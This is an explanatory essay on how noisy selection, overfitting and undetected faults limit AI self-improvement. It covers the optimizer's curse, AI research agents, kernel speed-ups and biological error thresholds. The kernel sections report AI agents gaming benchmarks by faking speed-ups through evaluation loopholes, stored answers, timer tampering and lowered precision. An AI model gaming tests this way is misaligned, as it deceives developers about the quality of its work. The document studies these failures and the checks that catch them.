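A developer who tests many candidates and adopts the one with the highest score will usually get less improvement than the score suggests. A high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck, so the top candidate tends to be luckier than the rest. The effect grows with the number of candidates, and AI systems can propose thousands. The winner is still usually better than a candidate picked at random, so an inflated score doesn't necessarily mean lost progress.

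### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate even if all the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Suppose that *n* candidates have the same true value, that the developer scores each one once, and that the scores vary around the true value with a noise floor of σ. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest score is too high by *E*ₙ × σ on average, where

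*E*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*. The formula weights each possible score by the chance that one candidate gets it and all the others score lower. It is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The last column below uses the noise floor of 0.208 percentage points from the audit by Zhao and colleagues.

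| Candidates of equal value | Average excess in the winner's score | Excess in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 0.67 |

In that audit, a change had to add about 0.6 points to pass the strictest correction for luck. The best of 1,000 useless changes would usually appear to add more than that. Testing a hundred times as many candidates only about doubles the excess due to luck, which is still below 5σ for a million candidates.

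The optimizer's curse weakens as the candidates' true values move further apart. With three equal candidates, the winner falls short of its score by 0.85σ on average. If the true values are 1σ apart, the shortfall is 0.54σ and the best candidate wins 73% of the time. At 3σ apart, the shortfall is only 0.07σ and the best candidate wins 98% of the time. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after finding an error in their simulation. Their original paper had put the shortfall in the 1σ case at 0.22σ, less than half the corrected figure.

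### Correcting for luck

The remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend is to combine each score with what the developer knew beforehand. Suppose that the true gains of candidates average *m* and have a standard deviation of τ. By Bayes' theorem, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is

*m* + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (score − *m*)

This pulls every score towards the average, and pulls harder when the test is noisy.

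Suppose *m* = 0 and τ and σ are both 0.2 points, so that real differences and noise are equally large and the fraction is one half. If the developer tests 100 candidates once each, the winner's score averages 0.71 points and its true gain averages 0.35, so half of the apparent gain is noise. A perfect test would have found a candidate with a true gain of 0.50 points on average, so the noise reduces the developer's progress by only about 30%.

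That loss grows as improvements get smaller. If τ falls to 0.05 points while the noise stays the same, the winner still appears to add 0.52 points, but its true gain averages only 0.03. With a perfect test, it would average 0.13. Cutting the spread of true gains by a factor of four cuts the progress from each round of testing by a factor of almost twelve.

The average candidate may also do harm. Let *m* be −0.4 points, with τ and σ back at 0.2, so that only about two candidates in a hundred are improvements. The winner of 100 then scores 0.31 points above the old system on average, yet its true effect averages slightly below zero. A developer who trusted the raw score would adopt it and usually make the system worse.

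The correction doesn't change the order of candidates that have all had the same test, but it can when some scores are more reliable than others, as a commenter pointed out under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the problem. With *m* = 0 and τ = 0.2, a gain of 0.6 points from a single run shrinks to 0.3, while a gain of 0.5 points averaged over four runs shrinks to 0.4, so the second candidate is the better choice.

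Another commenter objected that it isn't obvious what average and spread to assume. One answer is to estimate them from the scores. If the scores of many candidates have a standard deviation of 0.283 points, and repeated baseline runs show that noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the true gains must have a standard deviation of √(0.283² − 0.2²) = 0.2. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. It works less well for a new kind of candidate with no track record. It can also underrate breakthroughs, because the formula assumes that true gains follow a bell curve. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, as Hanson thought, a very high score is more likely to reflect a real gain than the formula implies.

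### Luck, overfitting and gaming

Two other problems can make a winner's score too high, and they need different remedies. Suppose a company scores 100 versions of a coding agent on the same 500 problems. The version with the highest score may have had a lucky training run or happen to suit those particular problems. This is the optimizer's curse, which occurs even if the company uses the problems only once.

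If the company uses the scores to design the next 100 versions and repeats this for a year, the agent may overfit to the reused test set by adapting to peculiarities of the 500 problems. The agent might also game the measure by learning to write code that passes the automatic tests without doing what the customer wanted.

New problems of the same kind would expose a lucky winner or an overfitted agent, but not an agent that games the tests, because it could game the new ones too. To catch that agent, the company would need a different kind of measure, such as an expert's review of the code.

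### How much AI research agents lose by choosing badly

Agents in machine learning contests show how large these losses can be. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on past Kaggle contests. Each agent wrote many candidate solutions and submitted the one with the best validation score, which is measured on data available during the search. Whether the submission wins a medal depends on its test score, which is measured on data the agent never sees.

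Choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of contests with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The best agent's actual share was about 48%. For two of the four agents, this change alone would have closed the whole gap to an agent that used test scores throughout, so their searches had found good solutions that the agents failed to recognize. Counting the best of the three solutions with the highest validation scores recovered about 10 points. These gains are somewhat inflated, because picking the best test score and then reporting that same score is another case of the optimizer's curse.

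Toledo and colleagues also saw one agent's validation score keep rising over 24 hours while its test results leveled off and then dipped slightly, and they suspected overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team at Meta, traced the decline mainly to inconsistent evaluation. In the older setup, each candidate chose its own validation data and reported its own score, so a candidate could be selected because of easy data or a bug. One bug produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of the search.

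The new setup scored every candidate on the same hidden data and used a separate hidden set for the final choice. With this setup, the agent ranked above an average of 71.8% of contest entrants after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. Under the old setup, the figures were 56.8% and 56.3%. Choosing the final solution with data from the search worked almost as well as using unseen data, which suggests that the agent had memorized little. The result was still about four points below what a perfect final choice would have achieved. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

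In the same study, eight workers that started from scratch on every attempt reached 65.2% after 72 hours, compared with 76.0% for eight workers that built on one another's candidates. One reason to expect this gap is that *E*ₙ grows slowly, so picking the best of more independent attempts soon brings little improvement, while a search that builds on its winners can keep moving to better starting points.

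*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) measured how much an agent's final results improve when better choices are made during its search. At each step the agent proposed 15 candidates. Its final results averaged 0.684 on the paper's scale without guidance, and 0.711 or 0.729 when one of two AI predictors chose which candidate to pursue. Choosing by actual validation score gave 0.748, and choosing by test score gave 0.759. In these contests, validation scores therefore achieved about 85% of the improvement that test scores did, while the two predictors, which only guessed how candidates would score, achieved 36% and 60%.

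### Why reused tests hold up

Overfitting to a reused test set has done less damage in machine learning than theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes two 2019 studies that looked for it. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old test mostly did better on the new one too. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests, comparing the public rankings that entrants could see as they worked with the final rankings on separate data. They found little substantial overfitting.

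Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are simple to describe, and so can't contain much information about a particular test set. They had an AI agent search for good models on eight datasets, then gave a second agent the training data and a summary, at most 32 tokens long, of the first agent's method. The second agent matched the first to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the first had improved its best score.

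The mathematics behind the explanation also shows why heavy reuse need not be disastrous. If feedback from the test could have led to at most *N* different models, then with probability 1 − δ none of their measured error rates differs from the true one by more than

√[ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*)]

where *n* is the number of test examples. Bertran and colleagues limited the feedback to one bit, telling the agent only whether each model had beaten its best so far. With 5,000 examples, the margin for the first model is 2.4 percentage points. After 50 tests and seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of feedback are possible, yet the margin only doubles to 4.7 points. The agents did at least as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores.

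These results are more reassuring about large gains than about small ones, because a margin of 2.4 points is far wider than the 0.1 or 0.5 points that later upgrades may add. Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis which found that overfitting when tuning settings is common and usually mild, but occasionally bad enough that the default settings would have done better.

The agents overfitted readily when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points in these runs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. A second agent working from a short summary could not reproduce any of these 38 false gains, so trying to reproduce a result can serve as a check. This check also wrongly flagged six of the other 64 points.

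### A predictor that became worse than chance

Lin and colleagues, whose AI predictor of experimental results was described earlier, ran into a more serious failure. Their system, LM2LM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose improvements to other language models. This training requires a score for every proposal, and a typical plan would involve 25,600 proposals. One of their example experiments, training a model with 486 million parameters, takes about 45 GPU-hours, or 45 hours on a single chip. The team did not run every proposal, which at that rate would have taken 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. The 300 real experiments that they collected for comparison averaged about 14 GPU-hours each, and at that rate the full set would still cost about $5 million.

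Lin and colleagues instead asked GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, to predict each proposal's gain after reading the records of 100 real experiments. They used these predictions to train Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They ran four proposals from each model in 78 new situations, 60 with ordinary language models and 18 with diffusion models, which fill in missing words across a passage. They counted a proposal as harmful if it raised the prediction error.

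| Model making the proposals | Harmful, ordinary models | Harmful, diffusion models | Average cut in error, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.4% | 59.7% | −0.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B shown 300 records | 40.8% | 13.9% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained on 300 past proposals | 71.5% | 54.2% | −1.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained only on the successful ones | 66.5% | 52.8% | −2.43% |
| GPT-6-sol | 52.5% | 38.9% | 0.47% |
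| GPT-6-sol shown 300 records | 29.6% | 0.0% | 0.46% |
| LM2LM | 39.2% | 7.6% | 1.28% |

Some of the small losses must be noise. On ordinary models, 22.5% of the original Qwen model's proposals produced a gain of more than twice the noise floor, compared with 50.8% of LM2LM's. By this standard, training more than doubled *p*, the share of candidates that work. GPT-6-sol with records made fewer harmful proposals than LM2LM, but its average gain was much smaller, so avoiding harmful proposals is not enough to produce large gains. LM2LM's proposals slightly harmed the NanoChat family of models on average, and much of its advantage came from the Qwen3 family. All the models in these tests were small.

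The predictor stayed useful only because Lin and colleagues kept correcting it. In a comparison run where they left its 100 records unchanged, the share of proposal pairs it ordered correctly fell from 72% early in training to 37% by the end, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The decline came from training on the predictions. The predictor had no record of one change to NanoChat's training and wrongly predicted that it would help. Training therefore rewarded proposing it, and its share of NanoChat proposals rose from about 30% to 79%. The same happened with other ideas the predictor overrated, so they made up more and more of the proposals. A predictor can be fairly accurate on a broad mix of proposals and still be wrong about most of the ones it rates highly. Asking it again wouldn't help, because its errors were systematic.

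To fix this, Lin and colleagues actually ran some of the top-rated proposals, 100 in total at three points during training, and added the results to the predictor's records. The first batch included seven proposals with the NanoChat change, and five of them did harm. The predictor's scores for the change then fell, and the share of proposals that included it dropped to 8%. In an extended run with a fourth round of tests late in training, the predictor still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at the end.

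Testing the same number of proposals from the model in training, but choosing them at random, cut the average gain on ordinary models by more than a third. Random testing took longer to catch the ideas that training was about to reinforce.

### What the remedies cost in time

Shrinking the scores takes no extra time once the developer knows the noise floor. It gives a more realistic forecast and can keep the developer from adopting a harmful winner, but it can't show which of two equally tested candidates is better.

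Testing on fresh data takes little time when a computer can mark the answers, because the developer only has to score a finished model again. But Hambardzumyan and colleagues got their fresh data by holding back 20% of their training data, which left the agent less to learn from. For an agent whose tasks last eight hours, a fresh test takes at least eight more hours, plus the time to write new tasks. One-bit feedback makes a test set last longer without adding any delay.

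Retesting only the winner adds little computation but makes the developer wait. In the earlier example with 100 candidates and an average gain of zero, four more runs of the winner would add 4% to the computation. The average of the new runs is an unbiased estimate of the true gain, because those runs weren't used to choose the winner. But if each run takes 16 hours, as in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, and all 100 candidates trained in parallel, the retest doubles the length of the round.

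Retesting several leading candidates also improves the choice. The table compares ways of doing this in the same example, assuming there are enough machines to do all the runs in a stage at the same time.

| Procedure | Training runs | Hours | Average true gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 100 candidates once | 100 | 16 | 0.35 points |
| Run 140 candidates once | 140 | 16 | 0.37 points |
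| Run 100 once, then the top ten four more times | 140 | 32 | 0.44 points |
| Run 100 candidates five times each | 500 | 16 | 0.46 points |

Forty extra runs help much more if the developer uses them to retest candidates than to try new ones. A developer with plenty of machines can avoid the extra wait by running every candidate five times at the start, but this takes more than three times as much computation. A developer short of chips has to wait for the retests, so the optimizer's curse delays its work.

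Refreshing an AI predictor involves a similar wait. The 100 real experiments that kept LM2LM's predictor accurate used about 1,100 GPU-hours and would have taken about 137 hours if run one after another. They averaged under an hour and a half each, so running each batch in parallel would have cut the wait to a few hours per batch.

A developer can also start the next round from the provisional winner while the retest is running, and go back if the retest fails. In the table's example, the winner of 100 single runs is worse than the old system about 1% of the time, so this would rarely waste work. But if the average candidate lowers the score by 0.4 points, the winner is worse than the old system about 60% of the time, and the developer would usually have to throw the new work away.

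## Speed-ups and extra copies as upgrades that need little checking

Some upgrades let an AI system do more work without changing its answers. Examples are a faster chip, a faster routine that returns the same numbers, and a second copy of a tested model. To check such an upgrade, the developer only has to compare the outputs of the old and new versions and time them both. The developer doesn't have to test whether the new version is more capable, which takes many training runs when the gain is small.

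Such a comparison can take minutes for a kernel, a program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on an AI chip. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write kernels and timed each candidate 50 times on every test input. The benchmark they entered rejects any kernel that takes more than five minutes to build. If a whole check takes ten minutes on one chip, the 128 accelerator-hours that Zhao and colleagues needed for a single training run would be enough for 768 checks.

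### How much checking each upgrade needs

| Upgrade | What can go wrong | What the developer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| More copies of a tested model | Copies share faults, repeat each other's work and compete for machines | Whether the group works well together |
| Faster hardware | A faulty chip miscalculates without crashing, or old software breaks on it | Outputs and speed on the new chip |
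| Equivalent code | The routine fails on input sizes or values that nobody tried | Outputs on varied inputs, and speed |
| Lower numerical precision | Rounding errors add up, or large numbers overflow | Outputs within a tolerance, then the model's test scores |
| Distillation into a smaller model | The small model loses rarely used skills | Every skill that matters |
| New training method | The gain vanishes at full size or against a fair baseline | New training runs with several seeds |
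| New architecture | Training breaks down at larger sizes, or old settings no longer suit it | New training runs at several sizes, with fresh tuning |

Even equivalent code rarely gives the same digits, because computers round. If a chip kept three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, since each sum rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. A faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, so the developer has to accept small differences and can miss a real fault among them.

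Lower precision means storing numbers with fewer digits to save time and memory. A common 16-bit format can't hold a number above 65,504. One fast kernel in the Amazon project gave correct answers for every input size but overflowed on extreme values. Qu and colleagues replaced it with a safer one, and the best speed for that problem fell from 1.62 times the baseline to about 0.48 times.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model computes a different function, and it tends to match the larger model best on the kinds of request that were common in its training. If its answers to thousands of ordinary requests were no worse than the larger model's, we would still know almost nothing about whether it had learned a skill that users need once in a million requests.

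### Measured speed-ups

Google DeepMind's May 2025 announcement of *AlphaEvolve*, an agent that improves programs, describes a small case of AI speeding up its own training. The agent, which is powered by Gemini, found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks. This sped up one of Gemini's training kernels by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%. The new method changed only how the chip divides the work, so the multiplication still gave the right answer. The team tested the speed on input sizes that the search had not used.

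Another of the agent's discoveries recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources by assigning jobs to machines more efficiently. It only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad ranking would waste capacity without corrupting any results. The agent also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for Transformers, by up to 32.5%. Human experts then confirmed the final version was correct for all possible inputs, so this upgrade still needed some skilled checking.

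A year later, Google was regularly using *AlphaEvolve* to design its next generation of AI chips. In two days the agent found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double a large model's training speed and improve its quality. Because the quality changed, Klarna couldn't have approved that upgrade just by comparing outputs.

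By November 2026, agents in the Amazon project had produced kernels that ran 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline on average across 209 problems. Of the candidates that the agents evaluated, 98.4% gave correct results, although many were no faster than their starting kernels. The first 2% of candidates supplied 81% of the gain in speed.

Speeding up a kernel speeds up the whole system by a smaller percentage. *Agentic kernels in production*, a report from Baseten, which runs AI models for customers, gives figures for complete models. Agent-written kernels and related changes cut the response time of two image models by 42.3% and 15.2%, and raised a language model's output by 5.5%. Qu and colleagues also expect smaller gains in real use, because the software that runs large models already contains well-tuned kernels.

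### The AI CUDA Engineer

Checking outputs and speed can still go badly wrong. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that rewrites AI operations as kernels for NVIDIA chips. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the agent's kernels matched or beat the standard version on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, and a few operations ran at least 50 times as fast.

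An outside user soon traced a 100-fold speed-up to a flaw in the evaluation program. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes this kind of trick, in which the kernel does nothing. The evaluation program reads the kernel's answer from memory that still holds the correct answer from the standard version, so the idle kernel passes and finishes almost instantly. Sakana apologized and said its agent had found other loopholes too, according to a statement reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

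The agent could produce real improvements, but they were smaller. *EvoEngineer* (2025) reports a median speed-up of 1.13 times in Sakana's original figures, 0.82 times for the kernels Sakana released, and 1.10 times when another team repeated the work with the flaw fixed. The original figure came from private scripts, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. Still, a developer who installed all the released kernels without timing them again would have made the median task take about 22% longer.

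Sakana's researchers later built a stricter benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They also ran a new version of their agent on 200 of the old tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times after they excluded flawed tasks. The flaws had allowed some kernels to get fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, for example by storing fixed answers to the test inputs.

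Agents were still gaming such tests in 2026. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which introduces the benchmark that the Amazon team used, reports that 14.5% of agents' submissions were rejected for cheating. The most common trick was to calculate in lower precision than the task allowed, and others included tampering with the timer. Up to 30% of a model's attempts on a benchmark for speeding up ordinary software were cheats that the correctness tests had missed, according to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*.

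Honest measurement errors are common too. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) lists ten such errors in 19 experiments, and each error led to a confident but wrong conclusion. Two of them hid real speed-ups. Running the whole test on a kernel already known to work exposed four of the ten.

Better tests catch many of these faults without taking much longer. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), tests on varied random inputs caught all nine faulty kernels in a set of 24 and passed all 15 correct ones. The Amazon team saved time by running its hardest tests mainly on kernels that set a new speed record. These tests covered only 2.6% of all candidates but about 95% of the record-setters.

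Proof is also more practical for a kernel than for a training method, because a developer can state exactly what the kernel should calculate. *LARK* (2026) describes a system that uses the proof checker Lean to compare kernels with their specifications. The system rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted faults. But Qu and colleagues found no formal tool that supported the newest features of their NVIDIA chip before the final run, so they relied on tests. The latest hardware offers new ways to make programs faster, but tools for proving those programs correct may take longer to arrive.

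### Fast minds and copied workers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example is an emulation, a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Once an emulation worked, people could speed it up by running it on faster computers, without learning how to design a better mind.

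*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) explores an economy built on such copies. Employers in this scenario train one emulated worker and then copy it as often as they like, sometimes for a single task. Hanson assumes that people can copy a brain without understanding it well enough to redesign it, so growth comes mostly from having more and faster workers. The economy might double every month or so. Brain copying, which Chalmers had set aside as a route to smarter AI, can make output grow very quickly even if no individual worker gets smarter.

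Getting the first emulation to work would take a great deal of checking. After that, an employer would know how well a worker does the job before making a thousand copies.

Copying a language model is already easy. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the computers used to train a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They suggest that AI able to do all AI research might cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two. They also note that an AI system can return to a saved copy of itself, which makes some failed upgrades easy to undo.

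But the first such AI might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The estimate of one or two months also covers every kind of software progress, including new training methods and architectures. The copies need little checking, but many of the upgrades they propose would need full training runs.

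### Why more thinking brings less than proportional progress

Amdahl's law can be written as a formula. If a share *f* of the work speeds up by a factor of *s*, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

Suppose an AI research project spends 60% of its time on thinking and programming and 40% waiting for experiments. If the researcher thinks and programs ten times as fast, the project finishes about 2.2 times as fast. If the researcher works a million times as fast, the project finishes only 2.5 times as fast. The same limit, Amdahl's law, explains why the Gemini kernel saved so little. Speeding up the kernel by 23% cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than 5%.

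The formula assumes that the project still needs the same experiments. A fast researcher could choose them more carefully, and if that halved the waiting, the limit would rise from 2.5 to 5. Better kernels would also shorten the training runs the researcher waits for. Neither would help much with a trial that depends on outside events, such as a six-month test of whether customers keep using a product.

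Extra copies also bring diminishing returns if they think alike. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that similar models draw on the same range of solutions. If each of 100 copies picked one of 100 possible experiments, and 90% of the time picked from the same ten, they would try fewer than 20 different experiments on average. Another 100 copies would add only about eight more.

A coordinator can reduce this overlap by giving each copy a different task. In an early Amazon test, an AI controller that did this found faster kernels than a simpler search on 35 of 38 problems in the same amount of time, but it did so by making 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When Qu and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts, the controller did better on only 15 of the 38, so assigning different tasks didn't seem to make each attempt more useful.

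Copies can also slow each other down. The Amazon project eventually ran more than a thousand agents at once. Early on, agents queued for chips that were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a chip while still building its program. A set of fixes, including building programs before reserving a chip, raised the number of candidates tested per hour 3.6-fold with the same chips and number of agents. The team concluded that the supply of reliable measurements probably limited the search, although it did not test this by changing the number of agents.

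### How much growth this route could supply

Better kernels can supply only limited growth, because no program can run faster than its chip allows. According to the benchmark's estimates, perfect kernels would run at about 10 times the baseline speed for ordinary operations and 38 times for low-precision ones. The Amazon kernels reached about 4 times and 9 times, so they could still become roughly 2.5 to 4 times faster. *AccelOpt*, which describes agents that write kernels for Amazon's own Trainium chips, reports raising performance to about 60% of the theoretical peak, so kernels on those chips could become at most 1.7 times faster.

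If AI efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, gains of 1.7-fold to 4-fold equal about five months to a year of ordinary progress. The real gains are probably smaller, because kernels already in use are often better than the benchmark's baseline and some of the work happens outside kernels. Lower precision and distillation could add more, but lower precision needs more testing, and distillation needs more still.

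Developers could run more copies for as long as factories can supply more chips. This could continue for years and make AI much more productive in jobs where many copies can work separately. Extra copies would help less with a skill that every copy lacks. The agents in the study that Salvaggio describes kept going when an approach was obviously failing, and a thousand copies might all make the same mistake. If the developer used the new chips to train a larger model instead, that model would compute a new function and need full testing.

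Developers don't always exhaust the easily checked upgrades first. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that architecture changes dominated the contest's early records, and that improvements to optimizers and kernels became more common later. Developers seem to try architecture changes early when those changes offer large gains, even though they take more testing.

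Speed-ups and extra copies could therefore support a burst of faster progress, but continued growth in what AI can do with each chip would soon depend on better training methods and designs. The burst would also make those harder upgrades somewhat quicker to test. But if faster kernels doubled the speed of every training run and the next gains were half as large, confirming each gain would still take twice as much chip time as before.

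## How missed errors build up over many upgrades

A self-improving system can keep improving even if some harmful upgrades get past its checks. How many it can tolerate depends on how much each good upgrade helps, how much damage each harmful one does, and how long the harmful ones stay in place. Biologists have studied a similar problem since the 1930s, because organisms make errors when they copy their genes and natural selection removes only some of those errors.

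### How many missed failures growth can absorb

Suppose that every upgrade adds 5% to capability, but a share *m* of upgrades also contain a fault that the check misses, and each fault permanently costs 30%. A clean upgrade multiplies capability by 1.05, and a faulty one multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.7 = 0.735. After *n* upgrades, capability has typically multiplied by

1.05ⁿ × 0.7^(*m* × *n*)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so capability grows in the long run if

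ln 1.05 + *m* × ln 0.7 > 0

Since ln 1.05 is about 0.0488 and ln 0.7 is about −0.357, *m* has to be below 0.0488 / 0.357, or 13.7%, for growth to continue. One missed failure in every eight upgrades is within that limit, but one in every seven is not. If faulty upgrades don't add the 5%, the limit is 12.0%.

The table shows the highest rate of missed failures that still allows growth for other gains and losses.

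| Gain per upgrade | Each fault costs 10% | Each fault costs 30% | Each fault costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.3% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 9.4% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

As gains shrink, a check that was good enough can become inadequate. Missed failures also slow growth below the limit. If *m* is 5%, capability takes about 22 upgrades to double, compared with 14 if the check misses nothing.

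A simple average would give a more optimistic limit of 15.9%. At a rate of 15%, the average capability of many such systems would rise about 16-fold over 1,000 upgrades, but the typical system would fall to less than 1% of its starting level. A few lucky systems would account for the whole average. Developers who could copy the luckiest system would therefore do much better than a developer working alone.

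The test in the earlier example passes 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. When half the candidates are good, about 6% of the adopted upgrades are bad. That share rises to 12.7% when only 30% of candidates are good, which is slightly above the 12.0% limit for upgrades that do only harm. A developer who ran low on good ideas could therefore move from growth into decline without any change in the test. But a fault that reduced every ability by 30% would be hard to miss, so losses this large would probably have to involve abilities that the test left out.

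The calculation also assumes that nobody ever repairs a fault. Suppose instead that *m* is 5% and the developer finds and removes each fault after 20 more upgrades on average. About one fault is then present at any time, which keeps capability roughly 30% lower than it would otherwise be. The system stays about seven upgrades behind but still grows by 5% per upgrade, whereas permanent faults would reduce its rate of growth.

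### Mutational load

Mutational load is the fitness, or success at leaving offspring, that a population loses to recurring harmful mutations. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated its size in 1937, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller applied the idea to people in 1950.

Suppose that a harmful mutation newly appears in a share *u* of offspring and lowers its carriers' fitness by a share *s*. Selection removes about a share *s* of the carriers in each generation, so their number stops changing when they make up *u*/*s* of the population. The average loss of fitness is then *u*/*s* × *s* = *u*. The harm done by each mutation cancels out, because a milder mutation hurts each carrier less but persists for more generations. For a whole genome with an average of *U* new harmful mutations per offspring, *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* gives the classic result:

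load = 1 − e^(−*U*)

With one harmful mutation per genome per generation (*U* = 1), the load is 63%. *Increased Transmission of Mutations by Low-Condition Females* similarly puts the loss at more than 60%.

The same trade-off applies to faults in an AI system. A fault that lowers performance by 10% and lasts for three upgrades does about as much total damage as one that lowers it by 1% and lasts for 30. Small faults are harder to tell from noise, so they may well last longer.

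Populations make up for the load by producing extra offspring. If offspring average one new harmful mutation each (*U* = 1), about 37% have none, so a parent needs an average of 2.7 offspring to leave one without any. The other offspring are like rejected candidates in AI development, which also use up resources. If *U* were 10, a parent would need about 22,000 offspring, which is impossible for people.

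*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* puts the human figure at between 1 and 10, and concludes that Haldane's formula doesn't describe populations like ours. The formula compares everyone with a person who has no harmful mutations, and no such person exists. It may suit many microbes better. *E. coli*, for example, has only about one harmful mutation per 10,000 genome copies.

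### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit how long a genetic sequence can be. Suppose that an intact sequence produces σ copies for every copy that a damaged one produces, and that each site is correct in a new copy with probability *q*. A sequence of *N* sites then has a probability of *q*ᴺ of producing an intact copy. It can hold its own against damaged versions only if σ × *q*ᴺ is greater than 1, which gives

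*N* < ln σ / (−ln *q*) ≈ ln σ / (1 − *q*)

With a tenfold advantage and one error per 10,000 sites, the limit is 2.303 / 0.0001, or about 23,000 sites. The limit is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage, so raising the advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the limit. Halving the error rate also doubles the limit.

The limit creates a puzzle about the origin of life. According to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014), an error rate of 1% limits a sequence to about 100 sites. Accurate copying needs complex machinery, but a molecule has to be long to encode that machinery, and it can't maintain that length without accurate copying. A developer could face a milder version of this problem if better testing required more complicated test software, which would also need testing.

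Many mutations are harmless, which raises the limit. In *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005) derived a formula that includes them. If 40% of single changes do no harm, the limit in the example rises from 23,000 to about 38,000 sites. They tested the formula on a simulated population of about 10,000 RNA molecules, each with 76 sites and a tenfold advantage for the right shape. The formula predicted that the shape would disappear at an error rate of 5% per site, and it disappeared between 4.5% and 4.8%. Szilágyi and colleagues report that counting harmless changes raises the tolerable error rate for one real molecule, the hairpin ribozyme, from 4.2% to 14.4%.

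A population can survive crossing the threshold. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) illustrates this with two types of organism. The first has three offspring and the second has two, but the first is twice as likely to produce mutants. If the first loses 20% of its offspring to mutation and the second loses 10%, the first leaves more intact offspring, 2.4 compared with 1.8. If the losses rise to 60% and 30%, the first leaves 1.2 and the second 1.4, so the population is taken over by the second type, which is less fit but tolerates errors better. A developer with unreliable checks might similarly do better with a simple, sturdy design than with a more capable one that breaks easily.

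### What the poliovirus experiments showed

The best-known attempt to push a real organism over the threshold used ribavirin, an antiviral drug, on poliovirus. Without the drug, each new 7,441-site genome contained about two mutations. A high dose raised this to about 15 and cut the production of infectious virus by more than 99%. In 2001 Shane Crotty and colleagues presented this work as a direct test of "error catastrophe", the loss of the fittest type beyond Eigen's threshold. According to virology.ws' *Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, a single change to the enzyme that copies the virus's genes made the virus resistant, and the changed enzyme makes fewer errors. This supports the view that the mutations themselves did much of the damage.

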